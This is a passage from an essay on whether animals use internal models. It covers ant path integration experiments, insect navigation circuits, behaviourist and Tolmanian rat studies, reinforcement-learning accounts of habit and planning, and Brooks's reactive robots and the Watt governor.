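An ant might instead learn a single response, such as walking the distance that usually brings it home. In *Acquiring, retaining and integrating memories of the outbound distance*, Narendra, Cheng and Wehner (2007) tested this by training Australian desert ants on five trips to a feeder 6 or 12 metres away, then halving or doubling the distance on the sixth. Ants released immediately afterwards walked the distance of the sixth trip, not the distance they had practised. Ants released after 24 hours no longer relied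 on the distance and navigated by the route.

The stored information can also guide more than one kind of behaviour. Voegeli and colleagues explain that an ant back from a feeder can reverse its stored home vector to find the feeder again, even several days later. Honeybees use what they have learned about distance and direction both to fly and to dance. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* describes how the angle of a bee's waggle dance indicates the direction of food, and how the duration of the waggle rises roughly in proportion to the distance. A habit of flying south for 300 metres would not by itself enable a bee to indicate the food's location in a dance.

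*Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (The Brains Blog, 2010) summarises a more controversial conclusion that Gallistel and King drew about the brain. Most neuroscientists explain memory by changes in the strength of connections between neurons. Gallistel and King thought such changes could not provide a read/write memory, and proposed that molecules such as RNA probably store the information instead.

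### Ants on stilts and stumps

If the ant steers by a stored total, it should make predictable mistakes when the total is wrong. The ants that experimenters carried from a feeder to their own nest made such a mistake when they ran away from it. When experimenters release ants somewhere else, the ants walk in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, for roughly the right distance, and then search for a nest that isn't there. They can't be following a scent trail or heading for something they see at the nest.

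In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf showed that they could also make ants misjudge the distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel to a feeder. They caught the ants there, then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and cut other ants' legs short. They then put each ant, with food in its jaws, in a parallel channel and recorded where it stopped walking straight and started to search. Each group had 25 ants.

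| Legs | Median distance when altered at the feeder | Median distance when altered before leaving the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants behaved as if they had registered the number of strides on the way out and then walked the same number back. They went too far when their strides were lengthened and stopped too soon when their strides were shortened. The last column comes from a later test of the altered ants, after they had returned to the nest and walked out to the feeder again. Their strides were now the same length in both directions and their errors disappeared, which shows that the alterations had not simply confused or weakened them.

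The ants were not just timing their walk either. Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, so they would have stopped short if they had walked for a fixed time. Instead, they walked one and a half times the distance home.

The stride count explains the sizes of the errors less well. Stumps shortened the ants' strides by about a third, and the ants stopped 44% short. Stilts lengthened the strides by only 14%, too little to explain an overshoot of 50%. Wittlinger and his colleagues predicted a distance of 14.25 metres by correcting for walking speed, but their correction assumed that ants on stilts would run much faster than these ants did. The direction of the errors, and their disappearance in the second test, are better evidence for the stride count than the exact size of the overshoot.

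However, ants do more than add up their strides. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that they still navigate accurately when part of the trip crosses a series of hills, even though the hills make them walk further than the horizontal distance. The stored quantity therefore corresponds to horizontal distance, which the ant needs to get home.

### Adding vectors with neurons

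Neuroscientists have since found cells in insect brains that could perform this kind of addition. In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) recorded from neurons that respond to the bee's direction and others that respond to its speed. The two kinds converge in a region called the central complex, where the researchers also identified cells that might keep the running total. They also built a model of the circuit.

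The model represents a vector as a wave of activity across eight columns of cells, each of which stands for a compass direction. The position of the wave's peak gives the vector's direction, and the wave's height gives its length. To add two vectors, the circuit only has to add the activity in each column. For the ant that walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the columns would change as follows:

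| | E | NE | N | NW | W | SW | S | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m east | 30 | 21 | 0 | −21 | −30 | −21 | 0 | 21 |
| 40 m north | 0 | 28 | 40 | 28 | 0 | −28 | −40 | −28 |
| Total | 30 | 49 | 40 | 7 | −30 | −49 | −40 | −7 |

The bottom row is a wave of height 50 that peaks at the ant's direction from the nest, 53 degrees north of east, between the north-east and north columns. The home vector is the same wave shifted by 180 degrees. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so in a real brain the numbers would be rises and falls around a baseline firing rate. The circuit compares the home vector with the insect's current heading and turns the insect towards home.

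The best evidence that insect neurons add vectors comes from fruit flies. A fly in a crosswind may face north while it travels north-east, so its heading alone doesn't show where it is going. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, held flies in place and used moving dots to simulate flight in six directions. They found cells whose activity tracked the simulated direction of travel relative to the outside world. Four groups of neurons send these cells wave-shaped signals, each representing movement along one diagonal of the fly's body. The sum of the four measured waves closely predicted the direction signal, without any adjustable numbers.

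Lyu and colleagues then altered the waves by exciting the neurons that represent backward movement. The direction signal turned to point roughly opposite to the fly's heading, as vector addition predicts. Lu, Dickinson and colleagues independently studied the same circuit and found that disturbing one of its cell types disrupted path integration in walking flies, which links the circuit to behaviour as well as to other neural signals.

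These experiments explain vector addition better than they explain memory for the home vector. Lyu and colleagues suggest only that another part of the brain could sum the travel signal over time. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* uses a wiring diagram of the fly's brain to compare models that store the home vector as a single wave with models that store it as separate components. Ants do not behave as predicted by one popular proposal, in which a self-sustaining bump of neural activity holds the vector.

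More recent work on flies has studied a simpler memory, which stores only direction. A fly that loses a plume of scent can turn back towards it. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) proposes that the fly stores the direction in which it entered the plume as a wave in the strengths of connections between neurons. According to Neuroscience News' *Fruit Flies Use Memory to Track Smells*, flies can no longer turn back when researchers silence a group of neurons called FC2. The storage mechanism is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, Gallistel and King were right that insects write values into memory and read them back, but wrong that connections between neurons cannot serve as that memory.

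### Is a running total a symbol?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the ant processes symbols. Each of the model's eight columns stores a quantity that rises and falls continuously as the insect moves, and nothing in them resembles a sentence in Fodor's inner code or a string of digits in a computer. Perhaps the ant has only an analogue accumulator, like a car's mechanical mileometer, and the words "symbol" and "computation" just make this device sound more sophisticated than it is.

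A computationalist can reply that the format of the total doesn't matter. The total stands for the ant's position, and the ant acts on it even when it is wrong, so it meets Fodor's weaker condition whether it consists of digits or levels of activity. But this reply gives up part of Fodor's conclusion, because a system that adds vectors does not need a language. Whether adding continuous quantities counts as computation depends on the definition of computation.

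Gallistel and King's argument requires more than an accumulator, since a single accumulator holds only the latest total. An insect that revisits several places has to save old totals while it updates a new one, and then retrieve the right saved total.

Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, showed that bumblebees can do this. The bees walked between their hive and a feeder in a featureless arena, where the only compass was a pattern of polarised light overhead. After three days, the researchers rotated the pattern by 90 degrees, so a bee following its old memory would set off at right angles to the true direction. At first the bees mostly did so, but over repeated trips they shifted to the correct line. Once a bee had taken the correct line twice in a row, the researchers carried it to the feeder, so it had no outward walk to sum.

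The 13 bees in this test still headed mainly along the correct line, which they could have known only from a new long-term memory. They also searched now and then where the old memory would have led, so the new memory had not erased the old one. Bees can therefore store a vector alongside others and use it later, which strongly supports the view that insects have a memory they can write to and read.

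It is weaker support for an *addressable* memory, in which each item has its own location. Nagle and colleagues discuss the western scrub jay, a bird that hides thousands of pieces of food. If it learns that a food is perishable after hiding it, it can still avoid that food. The jay seems to look up a memory and revise it. But they also describe a correlation matrix memory, a type of network that stores many associations in one shared set of connections. A cue, such as the sight of a tray, brings back whatever the network has associated with it, and no item needs its own location.

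### The dispute over insect maps

Even storing several vectors does not amount to having a map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that most researchers count something as a map only if it places multiple locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two. Edward Tolman developed the idea of such a "cognitive map" from his work on rats, and researchers have long treated taking a new shortcut between familiar places as the sign that an animal has one.

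*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes a simulated insect that takes such shortcuts without a map. The insect has a running record of its position, a stored vector for each feeder, and separate memories that link landmarks to directions of travel. It cannot combine two stored vectors. Suppose feeder A is 30 metres east of the nest and feeder B is 40 metres north of it. The insect finds no food at A, so it switches its goal to B and walks until its recorded position matches the stored vector for B. This takes it along a direct 50-metre route that it has never walked, ending 30 metres west and 40 metres north of A.

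Voegeli and colleagues found that real ants do much the same. They trained ants to visit two feeders in separate channels, about 4 metres apart, then removed the food and opened a new channel from the first feeder towards the second. The channel walls hid all landmarks. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn back on the side of the second feeder. Ants that knew only one feeder split almost evenly, eight to one side and nine to the other.

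The channels also restricted the ants' view of the sky, which distorts their compass in a known way. The researchers calculated where each ant should wrongly believe the second feeder to be, and the ants' searches centred closer to these places than to its real location. This would be hard to explain without an internal estimate of position that can be wrong.

The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel and his colleagues have argued since 2005 that honeybees do have maps. They caught bees at a feeder, released them elsewhere and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the vector that would have led home from the feeder, then searched in widening loops, and then most of them suddenly flew straight towards the hive. Some flew to the feeder first and then home. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had located themselves on a map and worked out a course.

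Cruse and Wehner's simulated bee also flies home from such places, because it comes across a landmark that it has linked with a homeward direction. The bees that flew to the feeder first are harder to explain. The model can reproduce their flights if the urge to go out and the urge to go home are both active and alternate with each other, but Cruse and Wehner admit that they don't know why the outward urge would be active.

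In 2014 Menzel, Gallistel and others reported that bees still got home after an anaesthetic had shifted their internal clocks and therefore their sun compass. They took this as proof that bees use a map. A large group of critics replied that the bees could have used the view of the surrounding landscape instead.

A sharper test would remove the running total. Suppose an experimenter takes an ant from the nest, where its total is zero, and carries it to feeder A, which the ant can recognise from landmarks. An ant that follows only the stored vector for B would walk 40 metres north and miss B by 30 metres. An ant with a map would recognise A and head straight for B. Voegeli and colleagues say that nobody has run this test under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees, though preliminary tests with *Cataglyphis fortis* gave no sign of a map.

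Wehner and Menzel disagree about how insects organise what they remember, but both accept that insects store information about places and use it to steer. Insects could therefore lack a map and still have representations, though lacking a map does affect whether they have a *world model*. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* points out that a map-like memory would let an insect recover its position from a familiar view, and also predict what it should see at a given position. The home vector alone doesn't allow that prediction. The ant's update rule tracks where its steps have taken it, but no experiment here shows an ant using the rule to compare possible steps before taking them, which Fodor's account of choice requires.

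Honeybees may fit that account better. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that a bee that follows another's dance recalls the landscape around the place the dance indicates, and expects to find those features when it flies there. If he is right, the bee predicts what its flight will lead to before it leaves the hive.

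## The behaviourist view and the experiments on rats

If Menzel is right, a honeybee that has followed a dance predicts what it will find at the end of its flight. A behaviourist would ask what the word "predicts" adds to a record of what the bee has experienced and what it does now. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, behaviourism's best-known defender, thought such words add nothing and often do harm, because people who name an inner cause tend to stop looking for one in the environment.

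### Purpose as a history of consequences

Skinner (1974), in *About Behaviorism*, listed twenty common beliefs about behaviourism that he thought were wrong. One was that it has no place for intention or purpose. He explained purpose by past results, where other people would cite a future goal. On his account, a person walks to a drinking fountain "in order to drink" because walking there has produced water before. Skinner called this process operant conditioning, and he used the term "reinforcer" for a consequence that makes an action more likely.

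In 1981 Skinner grouped operant conditioning with natural selection and the evolution of cultures as three kinds of "selection by consequences". In each, variants arise and their consequences determine which ones last. Hatchling turtles that crawl towards the brighter horizon need no plan for reaching the sea, and he thought animals need no plan for learned behaviour either. On his view, a child who has learned to ride a bicycle has changed, but has not stored a description of how bicycles balance.

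Skinner also argued that an inner copy of the world would explain nothing. Seeing cannot just be making a copy, he wrote, because we would still have to see the copy, and so on without end (Skinner, 1989). In a 1977 essay, he made much the same argument about maps. If a rat follows a map in its head, it must have learned to follow maps, and it might need another map to do that. In an extract from that essay in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 8* (2019), he wrote that since the body responds to the world at the point of contact, "making copies would ...".

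The regress is a problem only if using the copy requires something as intelligent as the whole animal. In the proposed circuit for insect navigation, the home vector steers the insect without anything having to look at it. The copy is also worth making for an ant that cannot sense where its nest is.

### Whether models exist and whether psychology needs them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides behaviourism into three claims: that psychology is the science of behaviour, that its explanations need not ultimately refer to mental events or inner processes, and that behavioural terms can replace or translate mental ones. Block used his conversation machine to argue against the third. A behaviourist can hold all three and still accept that something goes on inside the animal. Skinner accepted that an organism behaves as it does because of its present structure, and he expected physiologists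 to describe that structure one day, but he denied that psychologists had to wait for that description or guess at it in the meantime.

He argues for leaving out the inner step with the example of a child who won't eat a nutritious but unappetising food. The parents remove all other food, the child becomes hungry, and the child eats. If each step reliably leads to the next, we can predict from the removal of the other food that the child will eat, without mentioning hunger. The philosopher Carl Hempel examined the general form of this argument in 1958 and called it "the theoretician's dilemma". The argument is that inner states are useless if they don't connect inputs to behaviour, and unnecessary if they do, because a law could then link inputs to behaviour directly.

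But a law that leaves out the inner state may be too long to be practical. A heating controller with an integrator responds to the sum of all its past errors. An engineer could predict its output from the complete record of those errors or from the sum alone. The sum also explains why two controllers with quite different pasts now behave in the same way. Skinner could call this a mere convenience, but it is more than that if researchers can use a proposed inner state to predict what an animal will do in a situation it has never met. Researchers tried to do this in the experiments on rats.

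### Hull's stand-in for foresight

These experiments mostly tested the theory of Clark Hull, at Yale, rather than Skinner's. Hull held that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses, and that a link grows stronger when the response reduces hunger or some other need. Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, contrast this school with Tolman's, which explained action as the result of anticipating and comparing outcomes.

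Hull tried to derive goal-seeking from such links. He proposed that the closer a response is to the food, the more the food strengthens it. If the last turn before the food gains 1 unit of strength, and each earlier turn gains half as much as the one after it, then the first turn of a three-turn route gains 0.25 units and the first turn of a five-turn route gains only about 0.06. A rat that has tried both routes will come to prefer the shorter one without comparing their lengths.

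He also wanted to explain how a distant goal could affect a rat throughout its run. A rat cannot eat before it reaches the food, but it can salivate and make small chewing movements. Hunger and the sights along the way come to trigger these responses, which produce sensations. Since the sensations accompany every successful run, they become linked to every route that has led to food. If a barrier blocks the rat's usual route, the sensations still tend to prompt it to take the route with the next strongest link.

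Hull's answer to the charge that behaviourists cannot explain purpose is ingenious. It gives the rat an internal stand-in for the goal, but no record of what each turn leads to. It also made his theory testable in a way that Skinner's was not. The theory predicts that a rat will learn a route only if something at the end rewards it, and that its behaviour will depend on the strength of its stimulus-response links, whatever its responses now lead to.

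### Mazes without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. The first group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. The second never found food and improved only a little. The third found food only from the eleventh day on, and its errors then fell almost immediately to about the first group's level.

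The third group should not have formed the link after one rewarded run when the first group had needed many. Tolman concluded that the rats in the third group had been building a map of the maze all along, and began to use it once they had a reason to hurry. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found that they regularly overstated the result. The textbooks also wrongly presented Skinner as a stimulus–response theorist. The result does not prove beyond doubt that learning can happen without reinforcement, and behavioural theories can offer explanations of it. One is that the experimenters took the unfed rats out of the maze when they reached the end, which may have been a mild reward. Hull later revised his theory so that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal performs,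 but not how strong its habit becomes. Under this revised theory, even a small reward could have taught the rats the route.

An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt is harder to explain in this way. They put rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats made two runs to each side every day for a week. After every run they went into a cage with other rats, so any reward was the same on both sides. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial after that, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right.

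A follower of Hull could reply that the sight of food triggered a trace of eating even in a rat that had no appetite. That would save the theory by allowing a rat to link a place with what is there, which is most of what Tolman argued for. However, Spence and Lippitt got the opposite result when they trained thirsty rats. These rats passed food on one side of the maze during training, but when the experimenters later made them hungry, they still ran to the water. Rats evidently learn some things about a maze without reward, but they don't learn about everything they walk past.

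### Nineteen rats on path 6

Tolman's most famous evidence for a map came from an experiment on shortcuts. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 rats to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a path with several right-angled bends to a food box. After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the path beyond it and added new paths radiating from much of the table's edge. Twelve of these were six feet long and 10 degrees apart. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

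Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. Four or five would have done so if the rats had spread evenly over the twelve paths. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the one they had learned, where a habit should have led them. Nine rats took path 1, at the right-hand edge.

The rats may simply have run towards the light. The only light in the room was a 5-watt bulb six inches behind the food box, and it was still there during the test. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light had shone straight at the rats in training but reached them at an angle on path 6. Rats responding to a similar light should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, where the angle was much the same, and only five rats did. But a rat heading for the lamp would also prefer path 6 to its neighbours, because the lamp and the food had been in almost the same place.

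In most later experiments, the subjects did not favour the shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies, including the original, which describe 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the one they had learned, and in 26% they had no preference. One of the successful replications used four blind rats, and another failed when the experimenter repeated it within the same study.

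The lamp does not clearly explain the original result either, since it guided choices in only 6% of the experiments. Duvelle and Grieves list several other oddities, including that Tolman's rats came from strains bred for their performance in another maze. Tolman's maze also had six shorter paths on the left, leading away from the food, and when a rat chose one of these, the experimenters counted its next choice instead. None of this fully accounts for the difference, and even a study with a related strain found no significant shortcutting.

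But the failures are poor evidence that rats lack maps, because people also do badly in this maze, and people can certainly plan routes. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning*, people in a virtual copy of Tolman's maze either followed the route they had learned or headed for the light, even when the experimenters added distant landmarks or better cues from the body's own movement. So neither success nor failure in the sunburst maze is good evidence about whether an animal has a map.

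The experiment would not have shown what was inside the rats even if it had worked every time. Tolman and colleagues defined expecting food at a place as taking the path that points straight there when the usual one is blocked. They rejected defining it as a tendency to run down the trained path because their opponents could have accepted that definition under another name. Their final definition is still about what the rat does, so Skinner could have accepted it too.

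### Food that had made the rats ill

A better test of the question came in 1981, when Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed the value of an action's outcome without letting the animal learn about the change by acting. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and delivered a second kind from time to time whatever the rats did. They then removed the lever and gave some rats one of the foods followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick, until the rats refused to eat that food. Other rats had the same treatment with the other food.

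Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. All the rats had been ill and had eaten both foods in the same box, so the groups differed only in which food they had learned to dislike. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not have learned then that pressing now had a bad result.

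In later versions, each rat learns two actions, such as pressing a lever for one food and pulling a chain for another. When the experimenters devalue one food, by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill, the rat favours the action that produced the other. Solway and Botvinick describe an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues that used sequences of actions. Pressing the right lever and then the left produced sucrose, the reverse order produced a different carbohydrate, and pressing the same lever twice produced nothing. Rats that had eaten their fill of one food tended to perform the sequence that led to the other. Both sequences used the same two presses, so a link between a food and a single lever could not have guided the choice.

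These results are a serious problem for a theory that explains behaviour only by the strengthening of responses. Pressing the lever had brought only good consequences, never illness. If those consequences had merely strengthened pressing, the rats should have kept pressing as much as before. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now disgusting.

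Skinner could correctly reply that the illness is also part of the rat's history. A sufficiently detailed law about histories would cover it. But that law would have to state how a bad experience with a food affects only the actions that used to produce it, so it would in effect describe a store of relations between actions and outcomes.

Adams found in 1982 that long training can remove the effect of devaluation. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets had been paired with illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. The extra training had turned an action that was goal-directed in the strict sense into a habit. But Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats which could choose between two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training, and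 in 2018 de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Researchers now usually express the contrast between habit and foresight in the language of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, and corrects it after every experience:

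*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *α* sets how fast the stored values change. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the learner had stored. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble this error, which is a large part of why the theory appeals to neuroscientists.

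Suppose a pellet is worth 10, *α* is 0.5, and nothing follows the pellet. A model-free learner's stored value for pressing rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If illness then makes the pellet worthless, the stored value stays at 8.75 until the animal presses and gets a pellet it doesn't want. A model-based learner stores the fact that pressing produces a pellet. It multiplies the probability of a pellet by the pellet's present worth, gets zero, and doesn't press. Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved more like the model-based learner, and the overtrained rats more like the model-free one.

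The rule also shows why latent learning is hard to explain with stored values. In a maze with 14 choices, the first piece of food raises only the value of the last correct turn. On the next run, that value raises the value of the turn before it, and so on, so the effect takes about 14 runs to reach the start, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats improved after one run with food. Some variants of the rule learn faster by raising the values of all recent actions at once, but these include any wrong turns the rat took on the way to the food.

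A model-based learner needs a transition function and a record of each state's value. The obvious way to use them is to search forwards through possible actions. Solway and Botvinick propose that the brain instead reasons backwards, assuming that it has obtained a reward and inferring which actions would best explain this. In either case the learner uses a model to choose, as Fodor's account of choice requires.

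### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task in which the two kinds of learner respond differently to the same reward. It works like a choice between two buses. The blue bus goes to the north market on 70% of trips and the south market on the rest, and the red bus does the reverse. At each market the traveller picks one of two stalls, and each stall's chance of giving a prize changes slowly over time.

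Suppose you take the blue bus, end up at the south market by chance, and win a prize there. A model-free learner credits the blue bus, because taking it led to a prize. A model-based learner knows that the red bus is the better way back to the south market. The two learners should therefore treat the bus they have just taken as follows:

| Last trip | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
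| Usual market, prize | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Usual market, no prize | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual market, prize | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual market, no prize | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

Daw's 17 participants chose between symbols on a screen, and their choices matched neither column. A prize made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as in the model-free column, but this effect was smaller when they had reached the prize by an unusual route. A mixture of the two kinds of learning described their choices better than either alone. In the ventral striatum, where researchers had expected purely model-free prediction errors, brain scans showed a signal that reflected both kinds of learning.

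The evidence for planning and the evidence for habit in this task are both open to challenge. Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner could imitate planning in this task with a simple rule, such as "after a prize at the south market, take the red bus". Feher da Silva and Hare found in 2020 that people who received fuller instructions made almost entirely model-based choices, so some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from participants misunderstanding the task.

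Rats can also do a version of the task. Miller, Botvinick and Brody reported in 2017 that their rats relied mainly on planning, and that temporarily silencing the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, made the rats' choices less consistent with planning. This is better evidence that rats use an internal model than the sunburst maze experiment provided. However, rats need thousands of trials to learn the task, which gives them plenty of time to learn the kind of rule that Akam and colleagues described.

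### The successor representation

Peter Dayan described a learner in 1993 that fits neither category. It stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. This is the successor representation, *M*(*s*, *s′*). The value of a state is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward *R* in the state visited:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*)

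For example, suppose a rat always walks from room A to room B and then to room C, where the food is, and each step halves the weight of a visit. From A, the expected visits are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. If the food is worth 8, being in A is worth 2. If the food becomes disgusting, the value of A falls to zero as soon as the rat changes its record of what C is worth. The rat does not have to walk the route again or imagine it step by step. This learner therefore passes the devaluation test without using a transition function.

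A successor learner does worse when the route changes. Suppose someone puts the rat in B, where it finds that the door to C is now shut. The rat can correct its expectations for B, but the 0.25 stored for A stays the same until it walks from A to B again. A model-based rat would work out immediately that A no longer leads to food. In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. People adjusted better to new rewards than to new routes, as they would if they relied partly on a successor representation. But they did adjust to new routes to some extent, which a pure successor learner would not.

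In another 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the food. Solway and Botvinick report that the rats tended to take the medium path when a barrier blocked only the short one, but the long path when it blocked a stretch further along that the short and medium paths shared. If this result is sound, the rats inferred from one blocked path that another was blocked too, which they could not have done from stored expectations alone.

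Whether a successor representation counts as a world model depends on what the learner does with it. It does carry predictive information. If *P* is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, then *M* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, so an observer can recover the table as *P* = (*I* − *M*⁻¹)/*γ*. For the three rooms, this gives back the steps from A to B and from B to C. But these transitions follow from the rat's usual behaviour and don't show where an untried door leads. The rat also doesn't perform the inversion. As with Letcher and colleagues' model-free agents, an observer can extract the model, but the learner itself only multiplies and adds.

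*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum reflects how unexpected a movement is, whether or not it leads to a reward. When the mice kept making the same movement in response to a sound, this signal strengthened the link between the two. It could not teach the mice which movement led to a reward, but it could stabilise a link once reward had established it. Some stimulus–response psychologists of Tolman's day also thought that repetition alone strengthens a link. If they were right about some habits, a habit need not contain a stored value, and "model-free" covers at least two different processes.

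### What habit can still explain

Devaluation is the best evidence against the view that all goal-directed behaviour is habit. It has a clear control, it works with several kinds of action and several ways of spoiling the food, and it doesn't depend on how a rat finds its way around a room. Solway and Botvinick add a second test, in which the experimenters leave the food attractive but start delivering it whether or not the rat acts. Rats then perform the action less. They are therefore sensitive both to what the action causes and to what the result is worth, which are the two criteria for goal-directed action in the strict sense.

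The same experiments limit what we can infer from behaviour that is goal-directed in the broad sense. While the pellets were good, rats that had earned 500 of them reached the food box as reliably as any others, even though their pressing did not depend on what the pellets were worth. An observer could not have told them apart from rats that pressed because they wanted a pellet and expected pressing to produce one. The difference appeared only in the test without food that followed the illness.

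A behaviourist can explain much of an animal's reliable success in familiar conditions, and probably much of what people do on an ordinary day, by what has worked before. Such success is therefore not evidence that an animal predicts anything. The case for an internal model begins with animals that adjust to a change in the value of an outcome, or in the route to it, before they have had a chance to learn from the new results.

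## Enactivist and dynamical views of action without internal models

Skinner left the inside of the animal to physiologists, but other critics of internal models do look inside, and think they can explain what they find there without models. Three of their views make independent claims, though people often treat them as one. Rodney Brooks argued that a robot gets around better by sensing the world again than by consulting a stored description of it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that thinking is a process of continuous mutual influence, which differential equations describe better than programs do. Enactivists hold that purpose comes from the way a living thing keeps itself alive.

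### Brooks's robots

Many early mobile robots repeated a cycle of sensing their surroundings, updating a central model, using it to plan a route, and then moving. If someone moved a chair while the robot was planning, the plan could be wrong before the robot started to move.

In a 1991 paper, Brooks described robots he had built in layers. Each layer linked sensing to movement and could work without the layers above it. In his first robot, the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything the sonar detected nearby. A second layer made it wander in a new direction about every ten seconds, and a third looked for distant places and headed for them. The higher layers could override signals in the lower ones, but the lowest layer kept running, so the robot still avoided chairs on its way across a room.

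A later robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The part that found a can and drove up to it sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. So a person could also hand Herbert a can.

Herbert's behaviour is goal-directed in the broad sense, since the robot picks up cans from many different places. But it would fail the devaluation test, because nothing in it links its actions to the value of a can.

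Brooks allowed some forms of representation, despite the title of his paper, "Intelligence without Representation". Jordanous's 2020 history of the idea, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's reply to critics who thought he had banned representation altogether. He rejected explicit representations of goals and the schemes of traditional AI, which were based on an expected one-to-one match between objects in the world and items in the model. He added, "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world."

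Toto, a robot Maja Matarić built in Rodney Brooks's laboratory, had an internal model of its environment. It followed walls and stored each landmark it met as a node linked to its neighbours. When someone gave it a destination, a signal spread through the network from the destination's node, and Toto used the signal to choose its direction at each landmark. It had no central planner, but it needed stored information about places it could not sense from where it was.

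### The Watt governor and its computational rival

In the 1780s James Watt needed to keep a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the load on the engine changed. He geared an upright spindle to the flywheel and hinged two arms to the spindle, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens.

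Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard pair of equations for this, where *ψ* is the arms' angle from the vertical and *ω* is the speed of the flywheel:

*ψ″* = *n*²*ω*² sin *ψ* cos *ψ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *ψ* − (*b*/*m*) *ψ′*

*Iω′* = *k* cos *ψ* − *G*

The first equation describes how spinning throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down, and friction slows their movement. *n* is the gear ratio, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms, *b* is the friction and *m* is the mass of a ball. The second describes how steam drives the flywheel with a force that falls as the arms rise, while the load *G* holds the flywheel back. *I* measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed, and *k* relates the arms' height to the driving force.

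When the speeds stop changing, cos *ψ* equals both *g*/(*ln*²*ω*²) and *G*/*k*. With arms 40 centimetres long and a spindle that turns at the same rate as the flywheel, the arms settle at 27 degrees for 50 turns a minute, 52 degrees for 60 and 63 degrees for 70. If the engine is running at 60 turns a minute and the load grows by a fifth, its speed settles at about 55 turns a minute, so the governor leaves an error, like the proportional controller in the heated room. If the valve were fixed, though, the engine in these equations would keep slowing down under the larger load until it stopped.

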